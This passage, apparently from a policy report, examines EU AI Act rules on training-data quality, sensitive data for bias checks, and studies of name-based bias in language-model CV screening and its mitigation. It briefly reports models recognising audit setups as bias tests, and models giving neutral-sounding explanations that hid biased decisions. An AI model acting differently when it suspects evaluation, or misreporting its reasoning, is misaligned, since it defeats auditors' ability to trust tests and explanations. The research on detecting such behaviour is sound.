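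Few dataset creators answer such questions unless someone is likely to read the answers. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 datasets on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had documentation with every recommended section, compared with only 7.9% of those with no downloads. The section on biases and limitations, which an Article 10 auditor would want most, had the least text. The CV firm should therefore write its datasheet as it collects the data, while the people who know the answers still work there.

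### What audits have found

Even well-known datasets contain many errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They trained models to predict each label from the rest of the data and flagged examples where a model confidently predicted a different label. Human reviewers confirmed about half of these suspected errors. The estimated error rate was at least 3.3% on average and at least 6% for the ImageNet photographs. On the examples whose labels were corrected, a smaller model sometimes did better than a larger one that had scored higher with the original labels. A firm that uses a faulty test set to choose between models can therefore pick the worse one.

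Newer test sets have the same problem. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), experts rechecked 5,700 questions from a popular knowledge test for language models. They estimated that about 6.5% of questions overall had errors, but found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. An auditor therefore can't rely on a low average error rate to clear every part of a dataset, and the CV firm should sample labels separately for each occupation.

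Errors in recorded group membership are a particular problem for bias checks. Researchers have often used a dataset of 1,000 loans from a German bank in the 1970s to compare how credit models treat men and women. In *South German Credit Data* (2019), the statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the original documentation and found that the widely copied version had the wrong codes. One code covers both single men and some women, so nobody can reliably tell the borrowers' sex. Another faulty code listed 963 borrowers as foreign workers, when the correct number was 37.

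Other audits have found that whole groups are almost absent. *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen et al., 2022) reviewed 21 public collections containing 106,950 images. Only 2,436 images had a record of skin type. Ten of those showed brown skin and one showed dark brown or black skin. The lack of records is as serious a problem as the lack of darker skin, because developers can't calculate the imbalance in the remaining images, which number more than 104,000.

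Data preparation can itself create gaps in who is represented. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 experiments from 142 publications on fairness and found that researchers commonly excluded minorities at this stage, for instance by dropping small groups. A provider might do the same for a legitimate reason, since small groups give uncertain results. An auditor should therefore ask for the number of people in each group before and after cleaning.

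### When better data helped and when it did not

More varied training data may greatly reduce errors. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They also examined two common collections of faces and found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one and 86% of the other. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after the first results had become public. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. Microsoft said it had collected more varied training data, but it had also improved the classifier, so it is uncertain how much the data contributed.

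Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, assembled 656 skin images with diagnoses confirmed by laboratory tests. Existing models did worse on dark skin, and further training on these images closed the gap.

A better label can reduce bias even if the people in the dataset stay the same. An American program that selected patients for extra care used predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical needs. Black patients generated lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated their needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) reports that replacing the label with one that combined health and costs reduced the bias by 84%. For the CV firm, this would mean replacing the label "a recruiter invited her" with a measure closer to how well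 people did the job.

Balancing the number of people from each group in the training data often isn't enough to make a model equally accurate for each group. *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer, 2020) reports the results of training face recognition models 42 times with different proportions of men and women. Equal numbers did not produce equal accuracy. The gap was smallest when the training data contained more men than women, and the models with the smallest gap weren't the most accurate for either sex. The CV firm shouldn't assume that a model trained on a dataset with 50% women will treat women as well as men.

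Routine data cleaning can also make a model less fair. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (2023), Guha and colleagues ran more than 26,000 evaluations on five datasets, including credit and health data. Automated cleaning usually made no significant difference to accuracy or fairness, but when it did affect fairness, it was more likely to reduce it than improve it. Disadvantaged groups had more missing values in some datasets, but their data weren't generally of lower quality.

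In each successful example, researchers had first found a specific fault, such as missing skin types or an unsuitable label. It therefore makes sense that Article 10(2) of the Act lists examination before corrective measures. The CV firm should then retest the ranker after each correction, because a cleaner dataset doesn't by itself show that the product is better.

### Models trained on another company's data

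If the firm uses another company's language model, it can't inspect the model's training text. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) address this situation in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hypothetical recruitment system that uses such a model, without further training, to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist.

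They apply Article 10 only to the test data. Article 10(6) supports this, because it limits the data requirements to testing datasets where the development of a high-risk system doesn't involve training models. This narrower reading is more convincing because the paragraph refers to the development of the high-risk system, and because the broader reading would impose a duty that hardly any customer could fulfil. One could still object that a ranker built on a language model depends on training, whoever did it, and that the narrower reading lets a firm avoid the rules on training data by buying a model instead of building one. If the firm fine-tunes the model on its own 35,000 applications, however, those are training data and must meet all the criteria.

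The firm still has to make the whole system accurate and robust, and it needs information from its supplier to do so. The Act requires model suppliers to publish a summary of their training content and to give customers certain documentation. Punzi and colleagues point out that customers receive only a high-level subset of the full documentation. The AI Office and national authorities can request a fuller account, which includes the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models largely follows the same division.

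Article 25(4), on written agreements between providers and suppliers, is meant to fill this gap. But a small CV firm has little bargaining power against a large AI company, and Punzi and colleagues note that the AI Office hasn't yet published the voluntary contract terms that could help.

Article 25(2) gives the firm more specific rights in other cases, such as when it turns another company's finished chatbot into a CV ranker. Since the Omnibus, the original provider has had to hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will have good reason to include that statement in their terms, so the firm should look for it before it starts building.

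Punzi and colleagues propose a toolkit that divides Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 requirements and 488 questions. The questions on test data cover whether the firm treats similar qualifications from different countries as equivalent, whether its idea of a successful candidate repeats past under-representation, and whether each group is large enough for a statistically sound result. Suggested evidence includes the prompts and the results of ablation tests. Open-weight models allow further checks, such as which parts of a CV influenced the score, but their training data isn't necessarily open.

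The toolkit's questions about AI components used to prepare test data are especially valuable. If the firm has a language model label the test CVs and then uses the same model to rank them, a high score shows mainly that the model's rankings are consistent with its own labels. However, the toolkit sets no pass marks, and a small firm may struggle with its 488 questions. Punzi and colleagues have yet to evaluate it with users in real recruitment systems. One question still refers to Article 10(5), which the Omnibus deleted.

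### Using sensitive data under Article 4a

Checking whether the ranker puts ethnic minorities at a disadvantage requires knowing which applicants belong to them, but EU data protection law generally prohibits using data on ethnic origin. This conflict between non-discrimination and data protection is the background to the rule analysed in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024). The firm can compare results by sex or age under the ordinary data protection rules, because neither is a special category of data. It needs an exception to use data on ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation or health, which includes most information on disability.

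Article 4a, which replaced Article 10(5), provides one. It allows providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data to the extent "strictly necessary" for the bias checks and corrections in Article 10(2)(f) and (g). The text on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data* adds six conditions, all of which the firm must meet:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
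- The firm limits re-use by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the firm controls and documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
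- Its data protection records explain why it strictly needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

Strict necessity limits the amount of data as well as the type. If the firm expects the ranker's recall for one ethnic group to be about 80% and wants to estimate it to within five percentage points, it needs about 246 suitable applicants from that group. If one in five is suitable, it needs data on about 1,230 applicants from the group. A firm that recorded the ethnic origin of all 50,000 people in its archive would have to explain why it needed so many.

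The conditions on sharing and deletion create practical problems. An outside auditor may count as another party, in which case the firm would have to run the analysis itself and show the auditor only the totals. Once the data are deleted, nobody can repeat the original test, and the firm needs new data to check the next version of the ranker. It should at least keep the code, the group totals and a precise description of the sample.

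European standards will probably not settle what counts as strictly necessary. Davenport explained in 2025 that the working group was leaving out the old Article 10(5) because it was a conditional permission, not a requirement, and because the committee lacked the expertise to standardise phrases such as "cannot be effectively fulfilled". The firm can already use Article 4a, well before its Article 10 duties begin, because the European Union made it available early so that providers could prepare.

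Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer can now check the CV ranker's results by ethnic origin if it meets the same conditions, but the paragraph expressly creates no duty to do so.

### The dispute over Article 4a

The European Commission proposed a more generous rule in November 2025. It would have let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where "necessary" and everyone else where "necessary and proportionate". The Commission wanted to make it easier for companies to comply with data protection law while they looked for bias. The final recitals also set out a good argument for including more companies, namely that deployers can cause bias too and that a system outside the high-risk list can still do serious harm, for example by scoring applications for public permits or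 licences.

Parts of this plan drew objections from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported the wider permission in principle. They accepted that undetected bias may harm more people than the bias check puts at risk, and that no list of high-risk systems can be complete. But they argued that exceptions to a prohibition must stay narrow to prevent abuse. They wanted a standard of strict necessity to apply to everyone, and the permission to extend beyond the high-risk list only where bias could have sufficiently serious effects.

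The EDPB and EDPS complained that the proposal gave no examples and left it unclear whether other companies would be required or only allowed to look for bias. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, insisted that data protection authorities keep a central role in supervising the use of personal data, according to the EDPB's *114th Plenary meeting* (2026).

The legislators accepted most of these points. The final text requires strict necessity in both paragraphs, limits the wider permission to the kinds of bias that Article 10(2)(f) covers, and states that it creates no obligation. The text omits the authorities' wording on sufficiently serious effects, so a company can still rely on the permission for fairly ordinary systems.

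The change from "necessary" to "strictly necessary" may matter less than the dispute suggests, because the Court of Justice has long held that exceptions to data protection must be limited to what is strictly necessary. The authorities were still right to want "strictly" restored, because companies could have taken its removal from an existing rule as a sign that the legislators meant to relax it. However, under the strict rule, a cautious firm may decide that checking for ethnic bias is too legally risky and never find out that its ranker is biased.

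### Guessing group membership

The first condition in Article 4a requires the firm to consider alternatives to sensitive data. One is to guess each person's group from their name or address, which works reasonably well for some purposes but not others. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (Santamaría and Mihaljević, 2018) tested five services that infer gender from names on 7,076 people, and all did noticeably worse on Asian names. The errors therefore fall unevenly across the groups whose treatment the firm may want to check.

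Guesses about who belongs to a minority can seem accurate and still hide much of a real difference when the minority is small. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the ranker shortlists 20% of them and 30% of the others. A program that guesses correctly for 90% of each group labels 180 people as minority applicants, but 90 of them belong to the majority. The shortlisting rate is 25% for those 180 people and 29.9% for everyone else, so the measured gap is about five percentage points instead of ten.

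The estimated gap can also be too large if the guesses are related to the decisions. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) used addresses to guess the race of American mortgage applicants. Assigning each person to the most likely group generally exaggerated the difference in approvals, and the size of the error depended heavily on how certain a guess had to be before it was used. Using the probabilities directly tended to understate the difference. A firm that relies on guesses should therefore check them against a sample of people who have stated their own group.

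Data protection law also covers guessed characteristics. In *OT* (2022), the Court of Justice held that data which indirectly reveal a special category, such as a partner's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation, receive the same protection as data that reveal it directly. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), it added that the prohibition on processing such data applies whether or not the information is correct. A list of applicants' guessed ethnic origins therefore probably needs the same legal basis as a list of their real origins, and it is less reliable.

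### Synthetic data and encrypted computation

Synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel et al., 2023) found that synthetic test records gave better estimates of a model's performance on minority groups than the few real records alone. But the generator has to learn from records of real people whose group is known, so the firm can reduce its use of sensitive data but seldom avoid it.

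Stronger privacy protection in synthetic data makes results for minorities less reliable. In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2022), Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro tested three data generators that add random noise so that nobody can recover individual records. Some made small groups larger than they were in the original data, and others made them smaller. In both cases, models trained on the synthetic data lost the most accuracy for under-represented groups.

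The firm can also test the ranker with artificial CVs that differ only in the name, which requires no real person's sensitive data. This test shows whether the name affects the ranking, but not whether a criterion such as unbroken employment disadvantages real members of a group. That limitation may be a good reason for the firm to say that it strictly needs real data.

Encrypted computation keeps the real data but hides them from the people analysing them. In one version, each applicant's answer is split into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. If 1 means she belongs to the group, one computer might receive 5,831 and the other −5,830. Neither computer can work out her answer from its number alone, but each can add up its numbers for all shortlisted applicants, and the two sums together give the number of them who belong to the group. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues,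 2018) showed that developers can use such methods to train a model and check its fairness without seeing which group anyone belongs to.

The splitting itself adds no meaningful error. Someone who sees the totals might still identify a person in a very small group, so some developers also add noise. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Osoba and colleagues, 2024) describes how LinkedIn measures bias by race in the United States by combining encrypted computation, noise, guesses from names and addresses, and a survey of members. With a common privacy setting, the noise would typically change a count by one or two people. For a group of 100 applicants with a selection rate of 20%, that would change the rate by one or two percentage points, which is much less than the ordinary margin of error of about eight points.

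Legally, encrypted computation is better seen as a safeguard than as an alternative, because the firm would still be processing sensitive data. It might also conflict with the ban on transmitting the data to others if a second company runs one of the computers. The CV firm has a simpler option now that Article 4a covers deployers. Each employer can ask its own applicants about their ethnic origin, compare the answers with the ranker's results under the same six conditions, and send the firm only the totals for each group. Some applicants will refuse to answer, and those who fear discrimination may refuse most often, so the employer should report how many people in each round of recruitment did not answer.

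## Experiments on discriminatory outcomes and their reduction

The CV firm can use group totals from the employers that use its ranker to check whether the results differ between, say, women and men. It can also change the name on a CV and see whether the score moves. A ranker can pass one test and fail the other, because each detects a different kind of discrimination.

### Comparing groups and changing names

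An outcome comparison uses real applications. Suppose the ranker shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. The gap is ten percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A gap like this is typical evidence of indirect discrimination because it includes the effect of every criterion that puts women at a disadvantage, even those the firm hasn't considered. But it doesn't show which criteria are responsible or whether the employer can justify them.

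A matched-pair test compares the scores of two copies of a CV that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. If the copy with a woman's name regularly scores lower, the name must be the cause, which is evidence of direct discrimination.

Matched pairs can't reveal the effect of a criterion like unbroken employment, because both copies contain the same career break. Comparing outcomes can reveal that effect but may miss direct discrimination. If the ranker deducts points for foreign-sounding names, but the applicants with such names happen to be better qualified, the shortlisting rates may be equal and only the matched pairs will show the deduction.

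In a matched-pair test, only the pairs that get different decisions carry information. If b is the number of pairs in which the ranker shortlists only the man's copy, and c the number in which it shortlists only the woman's, the usual test (McNemar's) is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the firm tests 2,000 pairs and finds b = 60 and c = 40, the gap is one percentage point and χ² is 3.61, just under the 3.84 normally required for statistical significance. Many gaps in recent experiments are about this size, so a firm that tests a few hundred pairs will usually miss them.

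Comparing more than two names can make a model look more biased than it is. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave each profile six names and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In an early draft, they compared this gap with the difference between two runs of the same request, got a ratio of about 2.4 and took it for substantial bias. They later proved that even if the model ignores names, the gap across six scores should be about 2.25 times the gap between two by chance.

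### Language models and applicants' names

Economists have long sent matched applications to real employers to test for discrimination. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the design of a large American field experiment in which employers contacted applicants with distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. They gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications, based on real entry-level job advertisements, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on offering a phone screening.

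The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that training against bias first overcorrected and then became more neutral, since GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap by race or gender. This is plausible, but a single 2023 model is weak evidence for a trend across generations.

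For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black names were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, and the gap in shortlisting was probably no more than half a percentage point either way. These figures are averages over the five models, so they could hide a shortlisting gap of one or two percentage points in one of them. Morla and colleagues, who tested four models on 7,909 decisions, also found a small effect in hiring, with White men's names scoring lowest.

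A gap that favours women or minorities exposes a European employer to the same risk of a direct discrimination claim as one that favours men.

### Why the results conflict

Other experiments have found large effects, some in the opposite direction. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports significant discrimination in simulated CV screening, especially against Black men. The three models tested favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and women's names only 11%, according to the University of Washington. These were embedding models, which measure how close a CV's embedding is to that of a job advertisement. They probably get much less training against bias than chatbots do. A CV-ranking product may well use one kind of model to find candidates and another to score them, so finding no bias in the chatbot doesn't show that the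 whole product is unbiased.

The amount of context in the prompt also affects bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that an instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all bias in simple tests. They then added ordinary details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates, despite the instruction not to discriminate. The models' explanations for their decisions sounded neutral and showed no trace of the bias. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their reassuring result may not hold for a ranker whose prompt includes an employer's own details.

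A model can also favour women in one task and men in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, for two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was between 1% and 3% higher for the men's versions. But the men's versions also contained adjectives such as "decisive", while the women's contained adjectives such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues gave both genders' versions of 300 CVs the same adjectives, the name, title and pronouns explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect, and the adjectives explained the rest. Real applicants choose such words themselves, so a ranker that rewards "decisive" could disadvantage women even if the CVs had no names.

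The format of the question can affect a model's ranking as much as the applicant does. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four, an effect about twice as large as the biggest one for race, although the margins of error overlap. When they gave the models four identical CVs under different names, the models ranked them all equal every time and, when asked what the request was for, usually answered that it was a test for bias. The same happened when the CVs differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Such a test therefore can't show how the model treats real applicants, whose CVs are never identical. Hiding the comparison among CVs of varying quality worked much better, and the models then volunteered that it was a bias test only 2% of the time.

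Some apparent bias is instability in a model's scores. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models for ranking applicants can react as strongly to changes unrelated to any group as to changes in race or gender. A firm that finds that changing the name on a CV affects its score should therefore check whether an unrelated change, such as a different hobby, has a similar effect. A nameless copy of the CV is also useful for comparison. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored both men's and women's CVs below the nameless version and others scored both above it, which a comparison of men with women would miss.

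The CV firm should run its matched pairs through the finished product, using real job advertisements and employers' settings, and vary the order of the CVs. It should also plant a known bias, such as by secretly deducting points from one group, to check that its test can detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this and reliably detected large planted differences but not very small ones.

The choice of groups also needs care. Nearly all these experiments used names that signal race in the United States, which are of little use for testing how a ranker treats Turkish applicants in Germany or Roma applicants in Slovakia. Few tested for discrimination by age or disability, though a review of experiments on human recruiters, cited by Keita and colleagues, found discrimination against older and disabled candidates to be at least as severe as ethnic discrimination.

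Deleting names from CVs guarantees only that the name itself has no effect. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network at a historically Black or a mostly White university to anonymous CVs, the models became biased again. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test of nine models in which the wording of CVs without names revealed group identity.

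### Reducing bias before, during and after training

Developers can intervene at three stages. Before training, they can change the data, most simply by reweighting, which makes some examples count more than others. A common formula is:

weight = (share of the group × share of the label) / share of the two together

In an example with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, 500 applicants in group A and 250 in group B are suitable. Each group makes up half of the data, and 37.5% of all applicants are suitable. Suitable applicants from group B make up 12.5% of the total, so each gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.375 / 0.125, or 1.5. Suitable applicants from group A get 0.75. Unsuitable applicants get 1.25 in group A and 0.83 in group B. In the weighted data, 37.5% of each group is suitable, so the ranker is less likely to associate membership of group B, or anything correlated with it, with being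 unsuitable.

Developers can add a constraint during training, so that the model learns by reducing its prediction error plus λ times the gap between the groups, rather than the error alone. The developer chooses the value of λ, and a higher value normally gives a smaller gap and less accuracy. Another version trains a second model to guess each person's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model whenever the guess is right.

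After training, developers can change how a model's scores are used without changing the model itself. They can set a different cut-off for each group, reverse some decisions close to the cut-off, or reorder a ranking so that, for instance, every ten places include at least three people from group B.

When instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks used a further method, which changes the lists of numbers that a language model uses internally to represent text. They averaged these numbers over texts about, for example, women and men, and treated the difference between the two averages as the model's "gender direction". When the model read a CV, they moved its internal numbers along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting and usually to below one point, including in the test with universities. The method hardly affected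 general ability in two of the models and reduced it by 1% to 3.7% in the Gemma-3 models. The firm could use it only with a model whose internals it can access, which rules out most commercial models.

### What the methods achieve and cost

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares the three stages. It concludes that changing the data works with any model but gives weak guarantees about the loss of accuracy, that constraints during training typically achieve the best balance between accuracy and fairness, and that adjustments after training avoid retraining. The claim about constraints is doubtful. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) took the most accurate ordinary model and adjusted its decisions after training. This matched or beat the other fairness methods at every level of fairness on all the datasets tested.

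The reported losses of accuracy from reducing bias are often small. In *BiasGuard* (2025), two established methods of adjusting decisions after training lowered accuracy by 0.63% and 0.21%. The study's own method lowered it by 0.09% and improved a measure of fairness by 31%. The effectiveness of reweighting "depends on the fairness objective", according to the full title of *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025), so a firm that wants equal recall can't rely on a result about equal selection rates.

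Accuracy losses can be much larger. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built a small hiring model for an experiment, and its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 84.5% when they removed gender and nationality from its inputs. They had data on only 528 people and no separate test set, so both figures are uncertain.

Many of the good results come from old public datasets on income, credit and reoffending, and some depend on unrealistic test data. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight traditional methods with eight that put carefully chosen examples into a language model's prompt. The traditional methods scored 48% to 60% better on measures of fairness and 11% higher on accuracy. Earlier studies had praised the prompting methods because they tested them on artificial data with equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of good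 and bad outcomes. These equal numbers alone improved the fairness results by 36% to 138%. An auditor should therefore ask whether the mix of applicants in the firm's test data matches the mix its customers deal with.

### The price of equal selection rates

In the example, shortlisting 500 people from each group would equalise selection rates but cut precision in group B from 80% to at most 50%, because only 250 people there are suitable. Employers would also have to hold 250 more interviews. If they can't, the firm has to shortlist fewer people from group A. In the last row of the table, it drops 125 people from group A, of whom 75 are suitable, and adds 125 from group B, of whom 30 are suitable.

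| | Group A: shortlisted / suitable | Group B: shortlisted / suitable | Total: shortlisted / suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 500 / 400 | 250 / 200 | 750 / 600 |
| Equal rates, more interviews | 500 / 400 | 500 / at most 250 | 1,000 / at most 650 |
| Equal rates, same number of interviews | 375 / 325 | 375 / 230 | 750 / 555 |

These costs are real only if the label "suitable" is right. If recruiters mislabelled 150 suitable people in group B, as in the earlier example, the group really has 400, and the firm could shortlist 500 people from it with a precision of up to 80%, the same as in group A. Part of the apparent loss of quality would then be due to the wrong labels. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) makes the same point about measured performance, which is hard to interpret when the test data inherit the bias. In its simulation, changing the data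 to approximate a world without the bias nearly removed gaps of up to 22% in selection and false positive rates, without a constraint. Anyone using this method outside a simulation has to decide what a world without the bias would look like.

The firm can test this objection and shouldn't use it to excuse any correction it likes. According to the recruiters' labels, only 50 of the 750 group B candidates the ranker rejected are suitable, or about 7%. If 150 labels are wrong in the way described earlier, the true figure is 170, or about 23%. Employers could interview a random sample of 200 of these candidates, using interviewers who don't know the scores, and would easily see which figure is closer. This costs money, but without a check like this, neither the firm nor its critics can know how much equal selection would reduce accuracy.

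### Using group membership to correct results

Setting a separate cut-off for each group did best in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, but it is also the riskiest method under EU law because it treats applicants with the same score differently. Reweighting and constraints use group membership only during training, and the trained ranker applies one formula to everyone. This makes them easier to defend, although the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on either approach.

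The Court allows some positive action, meaning measures that favour an underrepresented group. In *Badeck* (2000) it accepted a rule in the German state of Hesse that guaranteed qualified women an interview in sectors where they were underrepresented, because an interview doesn't guarantee a job. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that gave professorships to women over better-qualified men. A shortlist is closer to *Badeck*, so an employer might be able to add qualified women to the interview list if national law allows it. But a firm that sells the same ranker in several countries can't safely build this in for every customer. The Council of Europe's *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems* examines positive action as a way to tackle algorithmic discrimination.

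Separate cut-offs for ethnic groups would also be difficult because the firm would need to know the ethnic origin of every new applicant for as long as it sold the ranker. Article 4a requires the firm to delete such data afterwards, so it suits a one-off correction to the model much better than a permanent rule.

Some critics object in principle to equalising figures between groups, because it can make people worse off without helping anyone. Suppose the ranker finds 80% of suitable men and 60% of suitable women. The firm could equalise these figures by rejecting a quarter of the suitable men it found. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), call this levelling down and argue that many fairness methods do it by default. They would prefer a minimum standard for every group. EU law doesn't always prevent levelling down. In *Cresco* (2019), the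 Court held that Austria discriminated by giving only members of certain churches a paid holiday on Good Friday, and that employers had to offer it to others until the law changed. Austria then abolished the holiday for everyone.

If the number of interviews is fixed, each place that a man loses goes to someone else, whereas a missed diagnosis in medicine helps nobody. Even so, in the last row of the table 75 suitable people lose their places and only 30 gain one. If equal treatment has a value of its own, that may justify accepting some loss of precision, but it hardly justifies deliberately rejecting suitable men to improve a statistic. A minimum recall for every group is the better target. If there are 100 suitable women and one in four of the additional women interviewed is suitable, raising their recall from 60% to 80% takes 80 more interviews. Better information about the applicants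 might reduce that number.

### The draft standard on bias

The European standard on bias, prEN 18283, could eventually help the firm choose among these methods. CEN and CENELEC began work on it in November 2024, and a draft came out in November 2026. It defines "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system and bias that results from the algorithm's design. Because this scope goes beyond the datasets that Article 10 mentions, it supports testing the rankings themselves.

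The scope also includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want, "according to their specification of the AI system". This wording gives the company considerable discretion. If the specification doesn't cover disabled applicants, the firm might argue that a gap in those applicants' results isn't unwanted bias. That argument would fail under discrimination law, which Article 10 refers to directly and which applies regardless of what a provider specifies.

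Davenport presented an outline of the text from June 2025. It had chapters on examples of bias, its management, its assessment, methods to reduce bias and methods to reduce its impact. The last two were each divided into raw data and annotations, such as recruiters' verdicts. No heading mentioned constraints or separate cut-offs, although the chapter on impact may cover them. The public parts of the draft give no numerical limit for an acceptable gap.

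### Whether recruiters remove or add discrimination

A recruiter still decides whom to invite, and *Better together* identifies correcting AI bias as one purpose of the human oversight the Act requires.

The Joint Research Centre tested in three steps whether human oversight reduces discriminatory outcomes (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

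1. They had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money.
2. They trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models used neither.
3. They asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose between 12 pairs of these people as employees or borrowers. A third had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third the generic one. Those with the generic AI received a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

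The professionals followed the two kinds of AI equally often, despite the warning. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. Even when the AI gave one candidate a clearly better grade, only about 55% of them chose that candidate, though most would have earned more by always following the AI. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers such guidance, along with data on their own decisions and possible biases.

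In an American experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people picked three of five candidates for interview across 1,526 trials. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, they chose White and non-White men equally often. When the AI favoured either group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made them 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotype for the job.

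The candidates in that experiment were about equally qualified, so participants had little reason to disagree with the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues asked their participants to choose among candidates who differed in age, education and interview scores, and paid the participants according to the results. These differences between the experiments may explain why the two groups of participants relied on AI to such different degrees. A recruiter choosing between the 20th and 21st names in a ranking is probably in a situation closer to that of the American participants.

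Evidence from a real workplace is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (*Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, 2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters can view a list of AI recommendations before searching for candidates themselves. They divided women's selection rate by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
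|---|---|
| AI alone, highest-ranked recommendations | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at them first | 0.85 |

American authorities often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Kaya and Bogers note that this rule may not apply in the EU. Two features of the study also weaken the comparison. Recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, so the vacancies in the second and third rows may differ. The rates also refer to all CVs online, whatever the occupation, so if more of the vacancies were for electricians than for nurses, the ratio would be below 1 even if every choice were fair. Still, the candidates whom recruiters contacted from the AI's list were a more equal selection than its top recommendations.

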